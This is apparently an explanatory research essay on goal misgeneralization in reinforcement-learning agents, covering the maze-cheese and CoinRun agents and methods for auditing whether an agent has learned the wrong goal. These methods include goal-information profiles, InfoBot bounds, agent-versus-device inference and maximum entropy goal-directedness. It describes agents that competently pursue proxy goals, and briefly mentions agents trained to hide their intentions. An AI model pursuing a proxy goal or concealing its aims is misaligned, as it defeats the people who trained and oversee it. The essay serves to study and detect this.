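# Goal-information profiles as a test for goal misgeneralization in trained agents

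## What goal misgeneralization is and how the maze agent shows it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The standard example is the maze agent, a neural network trained to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse often navigated competently to the corner without getting the cheese. A goal-information profile is a map of an environment that shows how much an agent's action at each point depends on which goal it has. Such a map might reveal a wrong goal, although researchers developed the underlying measure for other purposes.

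### The maze agent and its training

The maze agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Training changes the policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A state is the situation at one moment, which here means the walls of the maze and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The network takes in a small color picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

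The training distribution is the set of mazes the agent meets in training, and the test distribution is the set researchers later try it on. The two need not match. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made them differ on purpose. They changed a video game in which the cheese lies at a random spot so that the cheese always lay exactly in the top-right corner. When they went back to random spots after training, the agent ignored the cheese and navigated to the corner.

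The network that later researchers analyzed was trained differently from the one in the main maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, one for each n from 1 to 15, with the cheese at a random free square inside a top-right region of n × n squares. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes over 200 million steps. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, mostly studied the one with n = 5.

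It is too strong to say that the 5 × 5 network "ignored the cheese". Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split. They excluded mazes with cheese inside the 5 × 5 region, since those resemble training. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and in some of the others it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. By contrast, the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. The usual description of a mouse with no interest in cheese therefore fits the network that always found its cheese in the corner during training. The 5 × 5 network's behavior is more mixed, and a test that detects goal misgeneralization in one of these two networks might miss it in the other.

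### Losing the skill or losing the goal

Langosco and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for agents that do badly on new levels while acting sensibly toward the wrong goal. If an agent does badly because it no longer acts sensibly at all, they call that a capability generalization failure. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization depends on whether the agent's path looks goal-directed.

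Their other main example is CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that dies on the way or gets stuck has failed in capability, and Langosco and colleagues illustrate that kind of failure in the slides for the paper by altering the contrast of the agent's input image. When the coin is instead moved to a random place, the agent still clears the obstacles and reaches the end of the level, but it generally goes past the coin.

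The coin still has a small effect on the agent's behavior. An agent that could not see the coin would sometimes bump into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The real agent missed it less often.

It is easier to see that an agent has the wrong goal than to identify which goal it has. This agent would behave the same way in an ordinary level whether its goal was to move right or to reach the end wall, so the researchers ran a further experiment in which they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and every time walked through and kept going, which fits the goal of moving right.

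*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent that earns reward by visiting colored spheres in a hidden order. In training, the agent shares its world with an expert bot that knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows that bot capably and keeps incurring penalties, even though it observes its own past reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent following the wrong bot scored well below zero, which is why Shah and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization the more dangerous failure.

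Bad reward design did not cause these failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the CoinRun agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. The paper distinguishes this failure from goal misspecification, where the reward itself fails to capture what the designers want. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves in unwanted ways but scores highly on that reward. A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on its training reward, but only in situations where the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different behavior.

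### Why the training reward cannot tell the goals apart

In an example training maze, the cheese is in the top-right corner, 40 steps from the mouse. The intended objective is to reach the cheese. "Reach the top-right corner" is a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended objective in training but differs from it elsewhere. A policy that pursues the cheese and a policy that pursues the corner both walk the same 40 steps and collect 10 points. The training algorithm works from states, actions and rewards, and because these are identical for both policies, they give it no basis for moving the network from one policy toward the other. Generating another 100,000 mazes would not help if the cheese were in the corner of every one.

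Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the condition exactly. Write θ for a maze and V(π; θ) for the total reward, with later reward counting for less, that policy π can expect there. The maze is non-distinguishing if

argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_true(π; θ),

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. The condition runs in one direction only, because the point is whether training ever penalizes the proxy. In a non-distinguishing maze it never does.

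With the cheese fixed in the corner, every training maze meets this condition. The 5 × 5 set-up meets it less clearly. A mouse that always went to the extreme corner would often miss cheese a few squares away and lose reward. But a mouse that headed for the top-right region and only then looked for cheese would lose nothing in training, and it would still walk past cheese elsewhere in a test maze. A network trained this way has to learn something about cheese, which may be why the 5 × 5 network went for it in most test mazes while the n = 1 and n = 2 networks did not. That explanation is an inference from the set-ups, and neither group tested it directly. Langosco and colleagues did find, somewhat to their surprise, that agents kept using location as an imperfect proxy until the cheese region was quite large.

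When several goals would earn the same reward in training, other factors determine which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues point to random effects, such as the network's starting parameters, and to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the goal that is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or because it brings reward more often along the way. They also ran a maze experiment in which position could not matter. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in its training favored color over shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

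That is not a general rule either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on objects of various shapes and colors, some on one target and some on two targets in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Shape tended to influence the choice more than color. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents still preferred features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. Both the order of the tasks and the features they shared could change the final preferences. The agents therefore had definite preferences in situations the training reward did not cover, and knowing the final reward function would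 not have been enough to predict those preferences.

### Where an objective can be

An auditor must vary something to measure how an agent's actions depend on its goal. Whether this is possible depends on where the objective is.

Some policies receive the goal as a separate input. For example, a maze network could take in the coordinates of the square it should reach along with the picture. The policy is then π(a|s,g), where g is the goal, and an auditor can change the coordinates while keeping the maze fixed and see whether the next step changes.

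In other cases, the objective corresponds to an object in the observation. The auditor can still move or remove the object, but no separate input identifies it as the target. The goal is explicit both here and when it has a separate input, meaning that the policy receives it as an input that an auditor can change.

An objective can also be implicit, meaning that it shapes the policy through the training reward but is not an input to the trained policy. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back faster when more are left standing, so the best long-run policy is to chop sparingly. The agent can see the trees, but no input indicates that it should chop sparingly.

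The cheese is visible in the maze agent's input image, and anyone can move it, but nothing in the input identifies the cheese as the goal. The network could learn that only from the reward, which was equally consistent with the corner being the goal when the cheese was always there. This makes the maze agent an awkward subject for any test that works by changing the goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choices were often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment selected the goal, as if these features were a goal input that nobody had designed.

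### Measuring dependence in bits

Information theory has a standard way to say how much one thing depends on another. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, which gives exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess, and its entropy is about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to guess.

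Now suppose that someone tosses the fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. Mutual information measures how much the call Y reveals about the toss X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The last term is the uncertainty about the toss that remains, on average, after the call. A caller who is always right leaves none, so the call carries 1 bit. If the caller is wrong one time in ten, whichever way the coin landed, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the call carries 0.53. A caller who never looks at the coin conveys nothing. The measure is symmetric, so the toss and the call carry the same amount of information about each other. A call can never carry more bits than the toss had, so even a perfect caller conveys 0 bits about a two-headed coin.

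For an agent, the goal corresponds to the toss and the action to the call. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a maze agent is told to go to the cheese or to the corner, and an observer who knows the maze sees only the agent's next step. In a corridor that leads to both places, the agent takes the same step under either instruction, so the observer learns nothing about which one it received. At the decision square, where the routes split, the step of an agent that always obeys reveals the instruction and so carries 1 bit of information. The mutual information between goal and action at a state s is called the goal information, I(A;G|S=s). A goal-information profile gives its value at every state.

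The real maze agent accepts no instructions. In the mazes where Langosco and colleagues fixed the cheese in the corner, the agent's actions could not reveal whether it was responding to the cheese's location. The agent earned its reward in those mazes, and its wrong goal became apparent only when the researchers moved the cheese. Which measurement would have revealed the corner goal, and would it have done so before deployment?

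## The first view: measure how much the goal changes the action at each state

The most direct way to test whether a goal influences an agent is to change only the goal and see whether the agent acts differently. Goal information measures that difference at each state. An auditor can calculate it for any policy that takes its goal as an input, without knowing the training reward or guessing which wrong goal the agent might have learned.

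### Distance from the default policy

Suppose that each goal g comes up with probability p(g). The default policy is the policy averaged over those goals,

π₀(a|s) = Σ_g p(g) π(a|s,g).

It is the best available prediction of the agent's next action for someone who knows the state but not the goal. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *INFOBOT*, express goal information as the average distance between what the agent does under a particular goal and this default. For a single state s, that gives

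I(A;G|S=s) = Σ_g p(g) D_KL[π(a|s,g) ‖ π₀(a|s)].

The distance D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL[π(a|s,g) ‖ π₀(a|s)] = Σ_a π(a|s,g) log₂ [π(a|s,g) / π₀(a|s)].

The ratio inside the logarithm compares how likely an action is under goal g with how likely it is when the goal is unknown. The logarithm is 1 if the goal makes the action twice as likely and 0 if the goal doesn't change its probability. The factor in front weights each action by how often the agent takes it under that goal. Individual terms can be negative, but their sum cannot, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So the goal information at s is zero exactly when the agent has the same action probabilities under every goal that can come up.

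The formula expands to a difference of entropies, H(A|S=s) − H(A|G,S=s). The subtraction removes randomness unrelated to the goal. For example, an agent that steps backward one time in ten and forward otherwise, whatever its goal, has an action entropy of 0.47 bits. Knowing the goal does not make its next step easier to predict, so its goal information is 0.

Both the uncertainty about the goal and the number of available actions limit the goal information at a state. With four actions, the information cannot exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however many goals there are.

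### A T-shaped corridor

Suppose an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, and a fair coin flip sets its goal to the left or right end of the crossbar. In the stem, an agent that always pursues its goal steps forward under both goals, and the default policy also steps forward. Every ratio in the formula is therefore 1, and the goal information is 0 bits.

At the junction, the default policy assigns probability ½ to left and ½ to right. Under the left goal the agent always goes left, which gives log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. The right goal gives the same value, so the average is 1 bit, as at the decision square in the maze.

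Now suppose that the agent obeys only 90% of the time and otherwise takes the wrong arm. The default is still ½ and ½, and each goal contributes

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

That is the same figure as for the coin caller who is wrong one time in ten. An agent that turns left whatever its goal has a reading of 0, although it reaches the correct end in half of its runs. (An agent that always does the opposite of its goal has a reading of 1 bit, so the number measures dependence and not obedience.)

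The T also shows how goal information differs from an older way of finding important states. Reinforcement learning researchers had looked for bottleneck states, which lie on many rewarding paths or connect separate regions of an environment. Goyal and colleagues point out that every square of the T is a bottleneck, since the agent can't go around any of them. Only the junction is a decision state, where the agent has to act differently for different goals.

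Goal information also depends on how the agent came to be at a state. An obedient agent enters the left arm only when its goal is on the left, so someone who watches it there already knows the goal and learns nothing from the next step. The goal information is 0 bits. If an experimenter places the agent in the left arm and tosses the coin again, the agent has to turn around half of the time, and the goal information is 1 bit. The watcher's calculation weights the goals by p(g|s), the probability of each goal given that the agent has reached s, while the experimenter's uses p(g). The experimenter's version is usually better for an audit because it includes what the agent would do at a state under goals that rarely bring it there.

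### Where an economical agent needs its goal

Goal information originated in research on how living things might economize on information. The retina of a resting blowfly accounts for about 10% of the fly's energy use, and it seems unlikely that evolution would pay such a price for information the animal does not need. From that premise, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, worked out how little an agent has to know about its goal at each moment in order to act well. They looked for the policy that minimizes

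I(G;A|S) − β E[U],

where E[U] is the reward the agent can expect and β sets how much reward counts against economy. As β grows, the solution approaches a policy that collects as much reward as possible and uses no more goal information than that requires.

Their test environment was a grid of six rooms joined by doorways. The agent could move north, east, south or west, and any free cell in a room was equally likely to be the goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduced its value by a tenth. When the researchers varied β, more goal information always brought more reward, but with quickly diminishing returns. With half the goal information the best policy used, the agent still achieved close to 90% of its performance.

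They then mapped the goal information of the best policy, cell by cell. It was higher in the middle of the grid, where the goal could lie in any direction, and lower in remote cells, where most goals lie in the same direction. It was low beside walls, where fewer moves are useful. Doorways often had lower values than the cells around them, because only two moves make sense there, and a choice between two moves can carry at most 1 bit.

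The local peaks were in front of the doorways, sometimes several cells away, and were clearest where the lines between different doorways cross. An agent at such a crossing has to commit to one room or another, as it does at the junction of the T. Nobody had marked these crossings as junctions. The peaks came from the rewards and the layout of the walls, which is a good reason to take such maps seriously as a guide to where goals matter.

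In his doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, van Dijk (2013) repeated the analysis on a grid large enough that identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, equivalent to about 675 equally likely cells. The best policy needed an average of only 1.06 bits at each step. Most information about a distant goal doesn't affect the next move. A goal-information profile should therefore be mostly low even for an agent that obeys perfectly, so a low average over all states is not a reason for concern.

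The amount of goal information at a cell also leaves out whether the agent has already been acting on the same facts. A bee that flies out to feed, in an example that van Dijk and colleagues borrow from biology, first has to consider only which patch of its habitat to visit. The individual food sources matter once it arrives. To capture such changes, the researchers defined new goal information as

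I(G;A_t | A_0, …, A_{t−1}, s_t),

which is what the action at time t reveals about the goal to someone who knows the present state and has seen every earlier action. On the six-room grid they averaged it over sequences of up to five steps. Two of the darkest cells on the first map, with nearly equal goal information, now came apart. In the cell in front of a doorway, much more of the information was new. The largest transitions were at doorways and corners.

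Van Dijk later added the reverse quantity, the goal information that earlier actions depended on and the present one no longer needs. Both the newly needed information and the discarded information were high around doorways. An agent that passes through a doorway can discard the information about which door to reach, and starts to need information about where in the next room its target is. At the crossings between doorways, the agent needed new information, but there was no matching peak in discarded information. He concluded that there are two kinds of natural subgoal, and that only the doorway kind matches what reinforcement learning researchers usually mean by "subgoal".

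Van Dijk and Polani (2011) had already put such transitions to practical use in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*. They considered a set of tasks that share one environment and differ only in the goal. They treated the states where an agent has to take new goal information into account as subgoals, and used them to build a hierarchical policy automatically. In such a policy, a higher level chooses among ready-made courses of action, called options, and each option handles the individual steps. The map then became a tool for learning new tasks faster, which remained its main use.

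### Two readings of a low value

Van Dijk and colleagues describe two behaviors of an agent with little goal information. If going north is a good move for every goal and going east is good for only some, a policy that uses as little goal information as it can always goes north. It puts off choosing between goals for as long as possible. The researchers call this least commitment, after a planning method that delays decisions in the same way. One benefit is that if the goal changed halfway, the agent would more often already be on a good path for the new goal. Delay can also be risky, as for a driver who turns into a corner at the last moment, but the researchers assume that the reward already accounts for such risks.

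The other answer is that, to an onlooker, an action that depends little on the goal also reveals little about it. A policy that minimizes goal information delays revealing the goal for as long as possible, until the agent reaches a crossing, where one step lets the onlooker rule out every cell in the room the agent turned away from. Goyal and colleagues mention that another group used the same penalty on goal information to make agents share their intentions with one another or hide them.

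Both readings describe policies optimized to use little goal information, which ordinary training does not encourage. A normally trained agent might go north first for one target to the northeast and east first for another, even when both orders are equally short. Its profile would then be above zero at states where the profile of an agent optimized to use little goal information is zero, though nothing would be wrong with it. The states to examine are those where even the policy that uses the least goal information must use some.

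### InfoBot and the upper bound

Van Dijk and his colleagues worked on small grids where they could calculate the best policy. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks that learn by trial and error, with a method they named InfoBot. They trained agents to maximize

J(θ) = E[r] − β I(A;G|S),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, r is the reward, and β is the price of each unit of goal information. The agent learns to follow its default policy except where departing from it earns enough extra reward to cover the price.

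Calculating the penalty exactly means averaging over all possible goals, which is impractical if there are very many of them or if nobody knows their distribution. InfoBot therefore splits the policy into two parts. An encoder takes in the state and the goal and produces a random code Z. A decoder takes in the state and the code, but not the goal, and produces the action. Whatever influence the goal has on the action has to pass through Z, and by a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, the action cannot contain more information about the goal than the code does. The method then replaces the average code at a state, which is hard to compute, with a fixed bell curve q(Z) that has mean 0 and variance 1. Together these steps give

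I(A;G|S=s) ≤ I(Z;G|S=s) ≤ Σ_g p(g) D_KL[p_enc(Z|s,g) ‖ q(Z)].

(The paper's main text prints the second inequality the wrong way around, and its appendix has it right.)

Goyal and colleagues plotted the divergence on the right to map an agent's decision states in a maze. Its peaks match those of goal information only if both inequalities are fairly tight, and either can be loose. Suppose the encoder already produces clearly different codes for left and right in the stem of the T, but the decoder steps forward in either case. The code then carries 1 bit about the goal, and the action carries none. Or suppose that at some state the code follows a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1 whatever the goal is. The code then carries no goal information, yet its divergence from the fixed curve is about 2.9 bits. The training penalty discourages both kinds of gap but does not guarantee their removal.

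A high reading on such a map can therefore overstate how much the goal changes the action. A reading near zero, averaged over the goals, is more reliable because the true value lies between zero and the bound.

*Information asymmetry*, here withholding the goal from the default policy, gives the same kind of bound. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate default policy alongside the agent without giving it the goal, so it learned what the agent does on average, such as walking forward in a maze or keeping a simulated body upright and moving. The agent's divergence from this learned default is again an upper bound on the goal information, and it exceeds the true value by exactly the default's error. If an agent at the T-junction ignores its goal and turns left or right with equal probability, while the learned default predicts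 left 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.32 bits and the true value is 0.

The InfoBot experiments mostly tested transfer, meaning how well an agent performs in environments it did not train in. In the FindObj task, the agent starts in the central room of a three-by-three block and must find an object in one of the outer rooms, seeing only a small patch of its surroundings. Goyal and colleagues trained agents on small rooms and tested them on two larger sizes, FindObjS7 and FindObjS10. They compared InfoBot with an ordinary agent that received the goal as an input, and with an InfoBot network trained without the penalty.

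| Agent | Success on FindObjS7 | Success on FindObjS10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot network, no penalty (β = 0) | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The network without the penalty did worse than the ordinary agent, so the improvement came from the penalty and not from the split into encoder and decoder. The reported improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried five values of β in each grid environment and reported the one that gave the most improvement.

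These percentages show that the penalty helps an agent generalize, but they don't test the map. The exploration experiments are more informative about it. Goyal and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with two rooms, froze its encoder and discarded its decoder. They then trained a new agent in larger mazes and gave it a bonus for visiting states where the frozen encoder's divergence was high. The bonus for each state shrank as the agent revisited it. With three rooms, InfoBot's bonus led to success in 90% of cases, slightly below the 95% for a bonus based on visit counts alone. With five rooms, InfoBot's bonus reached 85% and the visit-count bonus 0%. A method that rewards an agent for encountering something unexpected reached 54%.

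The visit-count bonus used the same formula without the divergence, so the divergence accounts for the difference between 85% and 0%. An encoder that marked arbitrary states would be very unlikely to lead a new agent through five rooms, so this is reasonable evidence that the bound, though loose, picked out places that mattered in mazes the encoder had never seen. But this encoder was trained under the penalty, and most networks an auditor might want to examine have no such encoder.

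### From a map of subgoals to an audit

None of these researchers was checking whether an agent had learned the wrong goal. Van Dijk and his colleagues studied the economy of information in living things and looked for subgoals. Goyal and colleagues wanted agents that explore and transfer well. *IR-VIC* (2019) removed the external goal and applied a similar penalty to options that the agent learns for itself. It also looked for subgoals, which it defines as the states where the information stays high despite the penalty. All these researchers were interested in high values, which mark places worth visiting, whereas an audit would look for low values where they should be high. The argument for using the measure in an audit extends this research, and the experiments above do not test it.

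The auditor starts with the environment rather than the agent, and works out which actions would serve each goal in each state. In the stem of the T, one action serves both goals, so a reading of zero is correct. At the junction, no action serves both, so any agent that can reach either end on request must act differently there under the two goals, whatever its network looks like inside. In a larger environment with known rewards, van Dijk's minimization could help find such states, since its peaks mark where even an agent that uses as little goal information as possible still uses some.

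The next step is to calculate how high the reading ought to be. Let ε be the share of cases in which an agent takes the wrong arm, up to one half, and let h(ε) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With two equally likely goals, a result known as Fano's inequality gives

I(A;G|S=s) ≥ 1 − h(ε)

at the junction. An agent that obeys 90% of the time must therefore have at least 0.53 bits there, even if its mistakes are all under one of the goals. The inequality also works in the other direction. If the measured value is 0.1 bits, the agent cannot be obeying its goal more than about 68% of the time. At 0 bits it cannot do better than a coin toss.

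The threshold depends on how the auditor's chosen set of goals divides at the fork. If 70 of 100 equally likely targets lie to the left and 30 to the right, a perfectly obedient agent has 0.88 bits at the fork. If 95 lie to the left, it has only 0.29 bits. The auditor therefore has to compare each reading with the value for an obedient agent at that state rather than with a fixed number of bits.

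To measure the agent, the auditor places it at the state, supplies each goal in turn, and records the action probabilities. Their average is the default policy, and the formula gives the goal information. A map of 300 squares with 20 goals takes 6,000 runs of the network and no further training. Because the auditor reads the action probabilities directly, InfoBot's encoder and bound are needed only if there are too many goals to try and no reasonable way to sample them. An agent with a memory takes more work. A goal supplied earlier in the episode may still influence it, so the auditor has to supply each goal from the start of the run.

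A reading near zero at a state where the goal should matter means that the agent does roughly the same thing whichever goal it receives, which is wrong for at least one of the goals. Something other than the goal it was given is determining the action, perhaps a habit, a landmark or a proxy goal that never lowered the agent's reward in training.

Suppose a maze network receives the coordinates of its target, but in training the target was always the top-right corner. The network could get a perfect training score without learning to use the coordinates. If it did, an auditor who changed the coordinates at each fork in a training maze would find that the next step stayed the same. The profile would be flat, which would warn the auditor before the agent had failed at anything outside training.

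A test of overall performance can miss a milder version of this. On the six-room grid, half of the goal information was enough for nearly 90% of the best performance, so an agent could ignore its goal at many states and still score fairly well on average. A profile would identify those states. It could include states the agent rarely reaches, where a wrong action hardly affects the average but might matter a great deal.

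An auditor can't tell from the warning alone why the agent acts as it does. At the junction of the T, an agent that turns left under both goals might be heading for the left end, following the left-hand wall, or avoiding something on the right. Goal information is exactly 0 bits in all three cases, so the auditor has to look at where the agent goes to tell them apart.

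## The second view: infer the goal from behavior as a whole

Some researchers look at an agent's whole paths through an environment and ask which goal would best explain them. Their methods don't require the agent to take a goal as input, so in principle they apply to the maze agent, which accepts no instructions.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of working out a reward function from behavior. Researchers usually assume that the behavior has a goal. An auditor who suspects goal misgeneralization can't assume that, because the agent may have lost its skill instead.

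### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to estimate whether a system has a goal at all. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a system by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational pursuer of goals. Physics predicts a falling stone's motion better than a supposed wish to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a program that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far simpler explanation than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanism ("heat when it is too cold") and the goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple.

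In their formal version, a device is a fixed rule from observations to actions, and an agent chooses the actions that best serve some reward function, apart from mistakes. Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this contrast. For a path τ, they average over many possible reward functions R and many possible devices d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ|R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ|d) η_dev(d)

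The weights η are priors, which state how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone saw the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths there. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the updated probability of each candidate goal:

η_agt(R|τ) ∝ p_agt(τ|R) η_agt(R).

A single run past the decision square can be enough to settle which of the two goals better explains the mouse's path. Orseau and colleagues model an agent that takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose the mouse takes ten steps, and each is the only best step toward the corner. The likelihood of the path under the corner goal is then 1/11. If only the first six steps were also the best steps toward the cheese, the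 path contains four mistakes under the cheese goal, and its likelihood is about 17,000 times lower.

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20 × 20 grid. The candidate goals were every accessible square, plus the goal's actual position, wherever it was. A device could respond only to the type of square in front of it and the direction of its last move. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

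| Policy | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it happens on its old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

For the policy that went to the old position, the agent mixture made the path about 8 million times more likely than the device mixture did. The policy that found the goal everywhere also counted as an agent, so identifying misgeneralization takes both the likelihoods, which show that a policy pursues some goal, and a low reward, which shows that the goal is the wrong one. The definition classified all four cases correctly. But the researchers scripted these paths rather than taking them from a trained network, and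 their misgeneralizing policy never took a wrong step. The 5 × 5 maze agent would be a harder case because its behavior is mixed.

Someone also has to propose the candidate goals, and the number of candidates can change the conclusion. Suppose something moves ten steps to the right along a corridor. The device formula that Orseau and colleagues used gives ten identical moves in an identical context a likelihood of 1/286. With four equally likely candidate goals, one of which calls for those steps, the agent likelihood is about 1/44, and the probability that the mover is an agent is 87%. If there are 200 candidates and still only one calls for those steps, the agent likelihood for the same behavior is about 1/2,200, and the probability drops to 12%.

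Longer and more winding paths make the list matter less, since a simple device can't reproduce them. But Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals in their experiment, each a balloon of a different color.

### Goals that training behavior cannot separate

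Runs in the training mazes can't show an auditor which of the two goals the agent has, just as they couldn't show the training algorithm. The cheese is in the corner in these mazes, so each path has the same likelihood under both goals, and observing more runs never changes the odds between them.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the general form of this limit. If two reward functions result in the same policy, no algorithm given only that policy can distinguish them. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best in any environment. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, separate such cases from reward functions that favor the same behavior in the situations observed so far but different behavior elsewhere. Only the latter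 allow goal misgeneralization, and they can be distinguished only by observing behavior in new situations.

An observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal through experiments. According to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, this also requires that the agent's situation be fully observable and that the agent maximize its utility and generalize perfectly to new environments. They think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. The maze agent doesn't obviously meet them either.

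The auditor also needs some idea of which goals to separate, and learned goals can be messy mixtures that few auditors would list in advance. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

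Knowing an agent's goal may still not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows exactly how each one affects patients and their blood pressure in its training environment, where the first treatment succeeds 40% of the time and the second 60%. It then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. The paper describes two causal models that agree on everything observed in training but differ on these new patients. Under one model, the first treatment would succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first would succeed 80% of the time and the second 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behavior which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose,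 even knowing its goal.

The limit applies to predictions from old behavior. An auditor who can put the agent in the altered environment can observe its choice. But a bad choice there may come from a false belief about the environment, and an auditor using a method that infers only goals would mistake that false belief for a wrong goal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts from a candidate utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it with the most entropy. This is the least committed policy at that level, as random as it can be while still earning that much. For a single decision it has the form

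π_β(a|s) = exp(β E[U|a,s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β E[U|a′,s]),

where β here sets how strongly the policy favors utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random. As β grows it settles on the best action, and with a large negative β it settles on the worst.

The researchers then look for the β that best predicts what the real policy π does, and subtract the score of a random guess among the |A| available actions. Summed over the decisions in a run, this gives

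MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log₂ π_β(a_t|s_t) − log₂ (1/|A|) ) ].

(In longer tasks, the policy π_β also takes future utility into account.)

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either one. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The least committed policy that predicts this mouse best also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the score is 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues report this score as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit.

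A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the formula predicts every one of its moves when β is extremely negative. More generally, multiplying a utility function by −1 leaves the score unchanged, so a policy that minimizes a utility scores as high as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and defend it, arguing that the score shows how unlikely it is that a policy's result was an accident. They also suggest making the score negative when the policy achieves less utility than random behavior would. An auditor should use this signed version, because the unsigned score doesn't distinguish an agent that avoids the intended goal from one that pursues it.

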